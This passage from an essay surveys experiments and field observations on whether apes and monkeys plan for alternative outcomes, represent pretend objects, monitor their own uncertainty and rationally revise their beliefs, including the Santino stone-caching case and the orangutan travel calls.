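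Their more serious objection is that there were two rewards. A chimpanzee that thought "the stone may hit the left or the right" would hold both platforms, but so would one that simply wanted both pieces of food. That chimpanzee might also hold both platforms more often under the forked tube, because an exit above each piece of food would draw its attention to both.

Engelmann and colleagues replied in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* (2024), where "modal reasoning" means reasoning about what is possible. They accepted that the number of exits might have affected the chimpanzees' attention, but pointed to their earlier experiment, *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities* (2021), which did not have this problem. There, someone hid a piece of apple in one of two containers. A chimpanzee could bring both containers within reach by pulling both ends of a rope at once. If it pulled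 only one end, it got one container and lost the chance to get the other.

The chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they did not know where the apple was. In one version both containers were opaque in every trial, and the only difference was whether the chimpanzee had watched someone hide the apple. After finding the apple in the first container, the chimpanzees were less likely to open the second, which suggests they did not expect two pieces.

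This is a good answer to the objection about wanting two rewards, but the apple was already in one of the containers when the chimpanzee chose, so the chimpanzee was uncertain about the present rather than the future. In the forked tube, nothing has fallen yet. A chimpanzee might also think "maybe here" about each container separately, without understanding that the apple had to be in one and not the other. Redshaw and Suddendorf have suggested that animals may represent alternatives this way.

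Researchers can test the stricter understanding with four cups. One sticker is under cup A or B, and another is under C or D. If A turns out to contain a sticker, B must be empty, so the child should choose C or D next. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* reports that children do not do this reliably until they are five. Engelmann and colleagues report that chimpanzees also failed a related task, in which one place certainly held a reward and another only might.

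They suggest that both sides design the next experiments together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. This seems sensible, because each side can currently explain the other's favourite result by pointing to a feature of the task.

### Chimpanzees covering both exits

In 2026 chimpanzees did much better on a version of the original task. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues tested 21 chimpanzees with an upside-down U-shaped tube. The chimpanzees first practised catching food from a straight tube with one hand, then watched food drop through the U-shaped tube six times. Nobody showed them how to cover both ends.

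In the first session, when each chimpanzee was alone, 11 of the 21 covered both ends at least once. Four did so on at least half of their 18 trials, and one, Asega, did so on all 18. The chimpanzees then did the task in pairs, and then alone again. In that last session, eight covered both ends on at least half of the trials, and two of them did so every time. Asega did so on only half.

Warren and colleagues found no sign that the chimpanzees improved through repeated trials. They think competing with a partner may have made the chimpanzees try harder. Twelve of the chimpanzees had taken part in the 2023 experiment with the platforms, but the others were at least as likely to use both hands.

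The design of the apparatus may explain why these chimpanzees did better than earlier ones. The ends of the tube were lower and further apart, and the tube was fixed to the bars, so the chimpanzees could support their weight while reaching. No part of the tube led straight down from the opening, which may have made the two routes easier to notice. If the design did make the difference, the apparatus probably caused some earlier failures, rather than an inability to consider two outcomes.

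There was only one piece of food at a time, so wanting two rewards cannot explain why the chimpanzees passed. They might still have reached for both ends just because food comes out of tube ends, without thinking about where this piece would go. Warren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and are preparing two follow-up studies on it. Their experiment had no condition in which the food could leave by only one end. If chimpanzees covered both ends less often when they could see that one was blocked, that would be much better evidence of contingency planning.

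Even without that control, the results make it hard to claim that apes cannot solve the forked tube. If four-year-olds who cover both exits are credited with contingency planning, it is hard to deny the same credit to the most consistent chimpanzees. But Redshaw and Suddendorf admit that some children may also pass by matching a hand to each exit, so covering both exits may not show contingency planning in either species.

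### Kanzi and the pretend juice

Preparing for two outcomes means representing at least one event that will never happen. Pretending also involves representing something that isn't real. Bastos and Krupenye (2026) argue in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* that the same general ability supports both. They tested Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols and could answer spoken questions by pointing.

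An experimenter pretended to pour juice between empty transparent containers and asked the bonobo Kanzi where the juice was. Another experiment used pretend grapes. Kanzi pointed to the right place about 68–69% of the time, which was better than chance, although he got no reward. These figures come from Particle.news' *Bonobo Kanzi Shown to Track Pretend Objects in Rigorous Science Study*, which also reports that he chose real juice over pretend juice 77.8% of the time. This suggests that he did not believe the empty cup contained juice.

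Before the experiments with Kanzi there were only anecdotes, such as reports of chimpanzees playing with invisible cubes or treating sticks as dolls, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2026). Kanzi's results are better evidence because the experimenters controlled what he saw. But he was following a pretence that humans had started. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris said it would be a big leap to compare this with two-year-olds, who routinely make up their own pretend games.

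The results from one bonobo, Kanzi, challenge the idea that only humans can represent pretend objects, but they don't show what bonobos usually do. Kanzi grew up among people and had years of language training, which may have taught him to follow pretence. Bastos and Krupenye suggest that the ability goes back 6 to 9 million years, to the common ancestors of humans and other apes. That would be more convincing if apes without such training also passed. Kanzi died in March 2025 (Mongabay, *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations*, 2026), so further evidence will have to come from other apes. The experiment also did not test whether he could use his imagination to plan, because he only had to show where the pretend juice was.

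## Experiments on whether animals monitor and correct themselves

An animal might be capable of some kinds of self-correction but not others. A hiker who hesitates at a fork is sensing uncertainty. If she trusts a signpost over her memory, she is weighing evidence. If she asks whether she trusts signposts too readily, or whether reaching the summit is worth getting caught in a storm, she is judging her own standards or aims. Most experiments have tested whether monkeys and apes sense uncertainty, and a few recent ones have tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence.

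### Monkeys that decline hard trials

In 1997 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues showed rhesus monkeys boxes of pixels on a screen. On each trial, a monkey could classify the box as dense or sparse, or opt out. Englund and Beran report in *Studies of Primate Metacognition* that the monkeys opted out of the trials that were hardest for them.

In 2001, Robert Hampton tested whether monkeys can tell if they remember something. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test to win a favourite food or skip the test and get a less appealing food. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on the tests they had chosen than on the compulsory ones, so they seemed to have some sense of whether they remembered the picture.

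### The associative objection

In Smith's experiment, the pixels were still on the screen when the monkey decided, so it might have opted out without sensing any uncertainty. If a monkey classified boxes of medium density correctly half the time, those boxes would have led to a penalty as often as a reward. The monkey could have learned to avoid them, as it might avoid a fruit that sometimes made it sick.

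In 2006 Smith and his colleagues answered this objection by making the feedback hard to learn from. The monkeys classified several boxes in a row and got all their feedback at the end, in a different order from their answers. Englund and Beran give the example of a monkey that gets the first trial right and the second wrong, opts out of the third, and gets the fourth right. It receives two food pellets, then a timeout, and nothing for the trial it skipped. The timeout is for its second answer but comes last, so the monkey can't easily tell which box led to it.

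The monkeys still opted out, but they skipped some densities that they usually classified correctly and attempted some that they usually got wrong. Englund and Beran argue that this could not happen if the monkeys were responding to each box's history of reward and punishment, so they must have relied on how difficult the boxes seemed. This evidence may be less decisive than they suggest, because muddled feedback could also teach a monkey the wrong associations. A good reply to this objection is that the monkeys had very little chance to learn which boxes to avoid.

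A monkey might also opt out by default, because it feels no strong pull towards either answer. Hampton's monkeys couldn't have done this, because they decided whether to opt out before the test began. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe another check, in which apes and macaques looked for food hidden in one of several tubes. Apes tend to bend down and look inside when they haven't seen which tube holds the food. Better food should make animals keener to grab a tube, so if they looked only because nothing tempted them to choose, they should have looked less when the food was better, but they did not.

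Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes, and that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results. The evidence on capuchin monkeys is still unclear. They also note that people may rely on outside cues when judging what they know. An animal that uses such cues could therefore still be monitoring itself.

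### Carruthers' objection

Peter Carruthers has a different objection, which applies even if the monkeys had learned nothing about particular boxes. He argues that an animal can act on its uncertainty without representing that it is uncertain. A woman crossing an icy car park takes short steps because she is nervous, but she need not think about how confident she is in her balance, and she may not even notice her nerves. Likewise, a monkey looking at a borderline box might feel anxious and choose the option that relieves the anxiety, and an ape that looks into a tube might just be curious.

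A 2014 experiment shows how hard it is to rule this out. Rhesus monkeys earned a token for each box they classified correctly, but they had to cash in their tokens to get food, and a single mistake lost them all their unspent tokens. They could see the next box before choosing whether to classify it or cash in. Monkeys with many tokens cashed in on a wider range of difficult boxes than monkeys with few. Englund and Beran conclude that the monkeys were tracking both their confidence and the stakes. But Carruthers could say that a monkey with more to lose simply feels more anxious about the same box, as the woman would on an icy ledge.

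Some evidence suggests that a monkey's sense of what it knows is separate from the knowledge itself. Subias and colleagues describe studies in which monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, behaved as if they didn't know things they did know. Healthy monkeys also overestimate or underestimate their own performance because of misleading cues, such as how similar the pictures in a test look.

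Monkeys seem to opt out because of a fallible signal about their own memory or perception. That signal could be a feeling rather than a judgement. Carruthers' objection works against the view that monkeys judge their own minds, but not against the more modest view that they have feelings of uncertainty and use them. And if anxiety stops a monkey from making a bad choice, an emotion plays part of the role that the claim assigns to reason.

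### Chimpanzees acting on their confidence

In a 2015 experiment, Michael Beran and his colleagues gave chimpanzees a way to show confidence by moving. A chimpanzee answered a question on a computer, such as which symbol matched a photograph. If the answer was correct, a dispenser in another area released food a few seconds later, and the chimpanzee lost the food if it wasn't there in time. The computer gave no immediate sign of whether the answer was right, so the chimpanzee had to decide whether to go to the dispenser without knowing if food was coming.

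The chimpanzees left early for the dispenser more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Preschool children and some capuchins do the same. The chimpanzees had already answered, so they weren't avoiding a hard question. However, a chimpanzee with a vivid memory might have gone straight to the dispenser without judging how good the memory was.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, had chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. If they understood that their guess might be wrong, they grasped something Davidson thought required language. But they may just have wanted the cup less when they hadn't seen food go into it.

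Chimpanzees may also monitor their impulses. In a 2007 experiment by Theodore Evans and Beran, food piled up slowly within a chimpanzee's reach. The chimpanzee could take it at any time, but then no more would come. When the researchers also provided toys and magazines, the chimpanzees played with them and waited longer. That alone doesn't show that they were distracting themselves on purpose, because chimpanzees would probably play with toys anyway.

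The researchers therefore added a condition in which the chimpanzees had the same toys and saw the same amount of food arrive over the same time, but could not reach it, so they had no need to restrain themselves. If they played only because they had toys or were frustrated at not eating, they should have played just as much as when the food was within reach. Three of the four played more when they could reach it.

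Englund and Beran suggest that the chimpanzees had some awareness that they might give in, and used the toys to prevent it. The control makes this plausible, but the chimpanzees could have learned that playing near the food led to a bigger pile. Food within reach may also agitate chimpanzees more than food out of reach, and agitation may make them fidget more with nearby objects. The experiment tested only four animals, and it is better evidence that chimpanzees can distract themselves than that they know why they do it.

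### Apes that check conflicting evidence

An animal can feel unsure without comparing one piece of evidence with another. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, a 2022 study by Cathal O'Madagain and others, apes looked through windows into two boxes and chose the one that seemed to hold more food. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show the food through other windows, some with lenses that made it look larger or smaller. Melis and Monsó report that when the two views conflicted, the apes were more likely to look in from above before making their final choice.

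*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that the apes first checked the place where they had earlier believed the reward was. The researchers think the apes wanted to compare their reason for that belief with the new evidence. Because the conflicting evidence was equally strong on both sides, the experiment couldn't show whether apes give better evidence more weight.

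### Chimpanzees changing their minds

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, with five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda. Each experiment involved 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

In Experiment 1, food was in one of two boxes. An experimenter gave a weak clue by shaking one box so that something rattled inside, and a strong clue by turning the other box around to show food behind a glass pane. The chimpanzee chose a box after the first clue and could switch after the second. Half the test trials began with the weak clue and half with the strong one. Experiment 2 worked the same way, but the rattle was the strong clue, and the weak one was a trail of food leading to the other box.

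Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) explains that in some trials the chimpanzees had only one clue and one choice, and got whatever was in the box. They couldn't predict whether they would have a second choice, so they had a reason to take the first one seriously.

The chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, gives a sample of 15 for these experiments and chi-squared values of 14.03 and 20.52. These values measure how much the order of the clues helped to predict switching. If order made no difference, values that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

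The Financial Times article *Chimpanzees are better at reasoning than we thought* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the chimpanzees "did not attribute a fixed value to each type of evidence". Since the rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger in the other, a chimpanzee could not have succeeded by always following rattles or always ignoring them. But it could have succeeded with a fixed ranking that put seeing food above hearing it, and hearing it above finding traces of it. This would require comparing the clues, but not knowing why one was better than another.

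### The formal model

Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' choices with several mathematical models. In the rational model, each clue has a strength, and the chimpanzee's belief depends on the strengths of all the clues added together. The stronger the total evidence for a box, the more likely the chimpanzee is to choose it. The data archive for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) describes four rival models for the first two experiments. They make these predictions about the second choice:

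| Model | What the second choice depends on | Strong clue, then weak | Weak clue, then strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | Both clues added together | Usually stay | Usually switch |
| Belief perseveration | Only the first clue | Stay | Stay |
| Recency bias | Only the second clue | Switch | Switch |
| Cue saliency | Only the stronger clue | Stay | Switch |
| Null | Neither clue | Chance | Chance |

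The results are evidence that the chimpanzees were not just being stubborn or following the latest clue. They are less useful for distinguishing the rational model from cue saliency, in which the chimpanzee notices only the more striking clue, because both predict the same direction of change. The later experiments addressed this problem.

Probabilities show what a rational chimpanzee should do. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in box A or box B, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each clue:

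New odds for A = old odds for A × (probability of the clue if the food is in A ÷ probability of the clue if it is in B)

Suppose food is equally likely to be in A or B, and a chimpanzee gets a weak clue that is three times as likely if the food is in A as if it is in B. The odds for A are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, so the chimpanzee should choose A. It then gets a strong clue that is 12 times as likely if the food is in B as if it is in A. The odds for A become 3 to 12, so the probability is 20% for A and 80% for B, and the chimpanzee should switch to B.

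If the strong clue comes first, the probability of B rises to 12/13, or about 92%. The weak clue for A then lowers it to 80%, so the chimpanzee should stay with B but be less sure of it. It should end up choosing B with the same confidence in either order, but should switch only if the weak clue comes first. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so adding up the strengths of clues, as the model does, can be rational.

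### A third box and a repeated sound

In Experiment 3, the chimpanzees had a strong clue that food was in one box, a weak clue for another and no clue for a third. The experimenters removed the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzees chose. A chimpanzee that had noticed only the strong clue would have had no basis for choosing between the other two boxes. With the numbers above, the box with the weak clue is still three times as likely to have the food as the box with no clue. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* reports that the chimpanzees consistently chose the box with the weak clue. They must have kept track of more than one clue, but they didn't need to combine them.

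Experiment 4 tested whether the chimpanzees could tell new evidence from repetition. They heard a sound from one box, saw food in the other, and made a choice. Then the experimenter repeated the sound. In one condition, the sound was the rattle of the box being shaken, so repeating it gave no new information. In the other, it was food dropping into the box, so a second drop was a new event.

In the worked example, a second rattle from A should leave its probability at 20%. A second drop, if it is as informative as the first, should raise the odds to 9 to 12, a probability of about 43%. B would still be the slightly better choice, but a chimpanzee whose choices loosely followed the probabilities would switch more often. The real chimpanzees did switch more often after new evidence than after repeated evidence. But two drops may also suggest two pieces of food, and a chimpanzee that thought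 both boxes held food might have switched to get more of it.

### A stone in the box

Experiment 5 tested whether chimpanzees respond to undercutting defeaters, which discredit a clue without supporting an alternative. Each chimpanzee had weak evidence for one box and strong evidence for the other, and chose between them. If it didn't choose the box with the strong evidence, the experimenters cancelled the trial and repeated it. Otherwise, they showed the chimpanzee something that either discredited the strong evidence or left it intact.

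In the version with sound, the strong evidence was a rattle. The experimenter then took a stone out of the box and tapped it, which suggested that the stone had made the noise. On other trials, the experimenter revealed a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a pane with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear pane.

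The design needs weak evidence for box A, as the worked example shows. Before the defeater, the odds of A against B are 3 to 12, so B is the better choice. Once the chimpanzee learns that a stone made the noise, the rattle is no longer evidence of food in B. The odds become 3 to 1, and the probability of A rises to 75%. Without the weak clue for A, learning about the stone would only return the odds to 1 to 1, and even a chimpanzee that understood perfectly would have no reason to switch.

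*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that the 22 chimpanzees switched significantly more often after the defeaters than after the leaf or clear pane (chi-squared 16.27, *p* < 0.001). The effect did not differ significantly between sight and sound (chi-squared 0.11, *p* = 0.743).

Engelmann, the study's senior author, told Krywko (*The evolution of rationality*, 2025) that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80% of cases across the experiments, and that about 18 of 20 individuals fitted the expected pattern. So the result doesn't depend on one or two gifted animals, as the elephant results with the forked tube did. Engelmann thinks many species would pass the first two experiments, but expects only chimpanzees, and perhaps bonobos, to pass the last two.

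### A competitor's evidence

The same 2026 talk described a later experiment, again with 22 chimpanzees, on whether they take account of what others know. A chimpanzee chose a location with or without evidence, and a competitor then chose the opposite one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, but not always what the evidence was. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none (*z* = 2.02, *p* = 0.043).

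This is much weaker than the result with defeaters. A difference this large would arise about 4% of the time even if there were no real effect. The comparison also changes both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's, so a chimpanzee that switched whenever it had no evidence of its own would produce the same difference without paying attention to what the competitor knew. Ruling this out would require keeping the chimpanzee's own evidence the same and varying only the competitor's.

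### Whether this is reflection

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Other researchers' comments were mostly favourable. O'Madagain told Live Science that Experiment 5 shows a kind of rationality that Experiments 1 and 2 do not, because the chimpanzees had to keep track of the original evidence and connect the defeater with it. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye agreed that the chimpanzees seem to reflect, but was agnostic about the content of their reflection.

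Melis and Monsó argue that responding to this kind of defeater takes a basic form of reflection, and their argument supports the conclusion. A chimpanzee that thought "the rattle was no sign of food after all" would be treating the rattle as evidence and judging it misleading.

But a chimpanzee might pass by reasoning only about the boxes and what is in them. It hears a rattle and assumes the box holds food, then sees that a stone made the noise. It now has no reason to expect food in that box, and it remembers a trail of peanuts leading to the other one. This takes some understanding of what causes noises, but the chimpanzee need not think that it had a belief, or that the belief rested on bad evidence. The picture of the apple allows a similar explanation, since what had looked like an apple turns out to be a sticker.

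The stone may not be a pure undercutting defeater. A chimpanzee could take it to mean "this box has a stone in it instead of food", which is direct evidence that the food is in the other box. Or it might just dislike boxes with stones in them. To test for such reactions, the researchers ran extra trials in which the chimpanzees saw the stone or picture without any earlier evidence about the boxes. They concluded from the experiment as a whole that the chimpanzees understood how the evidence was connected to the food.

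Engelmann (2025) says the chimpanzees represent the "evidential relation", which he defines as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. If representing that connection is enough for reflection, then causal reasoning about boxes is a form of reflection, and the chimpanzees probably do reflect. But the experiment doesn't show that they think about their own beliefs, which is closer to what most philosophers have meant by reflection and much harder to test without language.

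A better test would make a source of evidence unreliable in general, so that the animal couldn't succeed by working out what is in a particular box. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Nonverbal Rationality?* with 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both used three different actions in turn, such as crouching behind a screen or lifting it. A child or animal that had learned that the second person was unreliable should have been wary the first time that person used a new action.

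None of the three groups distinguished between the two people. When they later had to choose, they followed the reliable one in 49.78% of trials. But all three groups became less willing to follow either person as the experiment went on, perhaps because they distrusted both or were confused. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that human adults do respond selectively, which suggests that the ability develops after the age of two.

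These results don't contradict the chimpanzee study, because no apes took part and a stone in a box is much easier to interpret than a person who is right half the time. But they show that the general test is much harder to pass. Blakey and colleagues also warn that such behaviour can probably always be explained, in principle, without reflection. The same is true of two-year-olds' behaviour, so anyone who rejects all nonverbal evidence of reflection in apes has to reject it in young children too.

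### Judging one's own standards or aims

None of these experiments tested whether an animal judges its own standards. Melis and Monsó mention that great apes are more likely to double-check where food is when the stakes are high or checking is easy. Such an ape adjusts how much evidence it gathers, but it need not consider whether it is usually too hasty. Researchers might test for this by giving an ape several different tasks in which its first impression is wrong, then seeing whether it checks more in a new task. Even if it did, the ape might only have learned that checking improves its results.

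Schleihauf thinks human reasoning is special because people discuss their beliefs. "We give and ask for reasons," she told Scientific American. Discussion probably helps people examine their standards of evidence. A friend can point out, for example, that someone believes every bad rumour about her boss but demands proof of anything good. A chimpanzee that follows a better-informed competitor can learn where the food is, but following doesn't teach it that it has been reasoning badly.

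Korsgaard's argument is mostly about judging one's aims, which is even further from what the experiments tested. The chimpanzees with toys came closest, since they may have been resisting an impulse. But they resisted a small pile of food to get a larger one, so the experiment gives no reason to think they questioned whether food was worth wanting. It is also hard to see how researchers could test for this, because they rely on food to get the animals to take part.

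## Observations of planning outside experiments

Wild animals have to find food and mates without a researcher to set up the problem or train them. If they plan, people who follow them for long enough should sometimes see it. But observers seldom know what an animal has learned or what it wants at the time. The best-known reports of planning outside experiments concern male orangutans, two populations of wild chimpanzees and a zoo chimpanzee called Santino.

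### Orangutans that call in the direction of the next day's travel

Some adult male Sumatran orangutans have large cheek pads and give calls that carry for more than a kilometre. A male faces one way throughout a call, which lasts about 80 seconds on average. Females use the calls to stay within earshot of the dominant male, probably because other males harass them less when he is near. They could follow him more easily if he travelled in the direction he called.

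Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, tested whether male orangutans plan their direction of travel and signal it to others. They analysed 1,169 calls by 15 males, whom observers had followed on 320 days between 1994 and 1999. For each call, they measured the angle between the direction the male faced while calling and the direction in which he had moved at various times afterwards. If the two directions were unrelated, the angle would average 90°. After a male's first unprompted call of the day, the median angle was 45° an hour later and stayed significantly below 90° for eight hours.

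The main evidence for planning comes from 41 unprompted calls that males gave just before settling down for the night. The median angle the next day stayed between about 50° and 70° until 4 p.m., about 22 hours after the call. The calls therefore predicted a rough direction rather than an exact route.

On 18 evenings, a male called at least 45° away from the direction of his last hour's travel. At 7 the next morning, his direction of travel was almost unrelated to the call (a median angle of 85°), but by 1 p.m. the median had fallen to 37.5°. If he had only been continuing the way he was already heading, his travel should have matched the call most closely at the start of the day. He seems instead to have made a detour, perhaps to eat, and then gone in the direction he had called.

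Learned routes are harder to rule out. A male who knows his range might visit certain places in a regular order and face the next one when he calls. Van Schaik and colleagues reply that the males' destinations changed from day to day, and that a new unprompted call predicted later travel better than the previous call did. These findings count against a single fixed route, but a male could have learned many.

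He might also already want what lies ahead, such as a female he heard that afternoon. The researchers set aside calls that came straight after a disturbance, but they couldn't know everything a male had heard or smelled earlier. If he already wanted to reach the female when evening came, and still wanted to at noon the next day, he may have planned his journey, but not for a need he didn't yet feel.

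The 22-hour figure is also less well supported than a figure of about 19 hours. The dominant male, Arno, gave 30 of the 41 evening calls. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between males, the link was significant at noon and 1 p.m. but not at 3 or 4 p.m., and the model gave no reliable result for several other hours.

### Chimpanzees that bring tools to termite nests

Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, catch termites by pushing a flexible stem into the nest and pulling it out again. If the nest is underground, they first need a stout stick to make a tunnel. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 25 hours of footage of 66 chimpanzees, recorded over a year by cameras at termite nests.

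The chimpanzees brought 190 of their 239 fishing stems, but only 8 of their 42 tunnelling sticks. This makes sense because the stems are fragile and come from particular plants, while the sticks last for weeks or months and chimpanzees leave them at the nests. They never took a tunnelling stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been no use. On seven occasions they brought both tools to an underground nest.

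Habit could produce the same pattern. If an adult chimpanzee has learned over years that picking up a stem on the way to a termite nest often leads to a meal, it may do so whenever it heads for a nest. It may not bother to bring a stick because there is usually one at the nest already. Infants never arrived with a tool, and juveniles brought 61% of their stems with them, compared with 85% for older chimpanzees. These age differences fit slow learning, but the ability to plan could also develop with age.

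A chimpanzee might also see a nest, want termites and only then look for a stem. But at 21 of 37 nests, the nearest suitable plants showed no sign of use even though chimpanzees had clearly fished there recently, so they had probably brought stems from further away. The cameras had a narrow view and often missed where the tool came from, so the footage can't show how far or how long the chimpanzees carried the stems.

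Musgrave and colleagues classify the behaviour as, at a minimum, planning for a current need such as hunger, so it doesn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. It is better evidence that chimpanzees prepare for the later steps of a task, since a stem is useless at an underground nest until there is a tunnel.

### Nests on the way to breakfast

In a study published in 2014, Karline Janmaat and her colleagues followed five adult female chimpanzees in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, for 275 days, during three periods when fruit was scarce. Janmaat explains the idea behind the study in *What animals do not do or fail to find* (2019). Many animals eat figs, so a chimpanzee that arrives late may find the tree bare. A female who plans should therefore set off earlier when the figs are far away.

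The female chimpanzees left earlier for distant fig trees than for nearby ones, and reached both at about the same time of day. They sometimes left up to two hours later when breakfast was another kind of fruit. Leaving early was risky because leopards are active on the forest floor in the dark.

The females also seemed to prepare the evening before. Chimpanzees build a new nest to sleep in each night, and *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* reports that the females were more likely to nest on the way to the next day's breakfast when that breakfast was figs.

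Early departures and fig breakfasts could go together without planning if females who happened to leave early found figs, while those who left late found none and ate something else. Janmaat replies that late leavers would then have stopped at empty fig trees before eating, which they did not do. The chimpanzees also travelled faster towards figs than towards other breakfasts. This is a good reply about departure times, but the placement of the nests is weaker evidence of planning, because a female who slept near a fig tree for some other reason would probably have breakfast there anyway.

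The commentary on route-planning raises two further objections. The first is that the females may have learned the timing before the study. The researchers left out repeat visits to the same breakfast tree, so the females couldn't have learned it from earlier visits during the study, but they had years of experience before then and may already have learned that leaving early for distant figs is worthwhile. The second is that a female presumably already wants food when she sets off. Janmaat's best answer to the first objection is that the females weighed several factors at once, and the more factors there are, the less likely a female is to have met the same combination before. Still, a fairly simple rule about figs and distance would cover most cases. The commentary suggests asking what a female would do if something delayed her. If she changed course for a tree that was less likely to be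 empty, habit would be a much weaker explanation.

Al-Razi, Muhayeyezu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal adaptation and the potential anticipation of overnight weather*, measured nests and weather in Nyungwe National Park, Rwanda, to test whether chimpanzees build their nests for the coming night's weather. In 9 of 14 comparisons, the overnight weather explained the chimpanzees' choices better than the weather when they built the nest. But most of the differences were small, and a cool evening usually meant a cool night. The chimpanzees may also have responded to a change in humidity or air pressure that they could already sense, which would require no thought of the night ahead. Al-Razi and colleagues don't regard their evidence as conclusive.

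### Santino's stones

Santino, a chimpanzee living on an island at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, threw stones at visitors across the moat. In 1997, after several days of unusually heavy throwing, keepers found five piles of stones on the shore facing the visitors. A keeper then hid and watched Santino take stones out of the water in the morning and pile them up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stone-throwing Santino the chimp shows apes can carry out plans* (2009), Santino did this before the zoo opened and waited until about midday to throw them. The next year he also began to break pieces off the island's concrete surface. Mathias Osvath described a decade of this behaviour in *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* (2009).

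Santino was calm when he gathered stones and agitated when he threw them. If he was preparing for an anger he didn't yet feel, his behavior would be evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. He would also have been planning in the service of an emotion, which makes it odd to treat planning and emotion as alternatives.

However, nobody recorded in detail how the chimpanzee made his first piles of stones. He might have taken the stones out of the water for another reason, then thrown them because they were nearby when a crowd arrived. If he enjoyed seeing people back away, gathering stones could have become a habit, especially as visitors came every day in the main season. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, reply that the behaviour became too complex for association alone, which wouldn't explain the hours between gathering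 and throwing, or the use of concrete. But the objection that a useful object can become valuable in itself applies to stones as well as to tools, and he may have treated loose concrete as another kind of stone.

Osvath and Karvonen therefore watched him from the start of the 2010 season, when guided groups came only occasionally. On the first day he displayed aggressively three times, standing upright with his hair on end, and each time the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked slowly towards them with two pieces of concrete in his hand. He stopped to pick up an apple and took a bite, then suddenly threw concrete at them.

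The next day, after two more failed attempts, he fetched a heap of hay from indoors, put it down eight metres from the visitors' area and hid projectiles under it. An hour later he threw one at the returning group without any display. Neither the researchers nor the keepers had seen him hide projectiles before. If this was the first time, past success can't explain why he hid them.

It was a single event, though, and he might have brought the hay for another purpose. His later behavior makes an accident less likely. Of the 46 projectiles the researchers recovered that season, 35 were under hay or behind logs or a rock. They saw him throw hidden projectiles eight times, never with a display beforehand, but he did display before seven of eight throws or attempts with projectiles in plain view. However, he could have learned to repeat the ambush after the first one worked.

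In 2010 he also prepared hiding places only on days when he had already met visitors, so he may still have been agitated from the last encounter. His use of hay is good evidence that he found a new way to get what he wanted, but weak evidence that he was preparing for a mood he would be in later. His behavior on calm mornings in earlier years is better evidence of that, but by then he'd had plenty of chances to form a habit.

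### What observation adds to experiments

An animal may fail an experiment because the task doesn't suit it. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give the example of gibbons, which did worse than other apes when they had to pick up a stick to pull in food. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things up off the ground. When the objects were at shoulder height, they did as well as the others. Motivation also affects results. Janmaat describes an experiment in which people waited two minutes for a larger amount of food 20% of the time, while chimpanzees waited 70%. People were more patient when the reward was money.

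Wild animals face problems that suit their bodies and matter to them, and nobody has recently trained them on a particular object. But no one knows how often Arno had walked the same way before, whereas an experimenter can count a raven's practice trials with a token.

Observers can partly control for what animals sense by recording where they look for food and find none. Janmaat's team recorded each tree that the female chimpanzees at Taï inspected, and 38% had no fruit. The sight or smell of fruit couldn't have drawn the females to look up at those trees, so they must have expected fruit for some other reason. These records don't control for what the females had learned.

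Observations are also hard to repeat. Santino hurt his hip at the start of the 2011 season and didn't throw or store anything that year. Janmaat told National Geographic that poachers' gunshots in Taï sometimes made the females move their nests, and the researchers couldn't find them in the morning. By her count in 2019, seven studies had tested whether captive chimpanzees plan for a future motivation, but only one had tested this in wild chimpanzees.

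### How far ahead

The intervals outside experiments are similar to those that researchers have tested in captivity.

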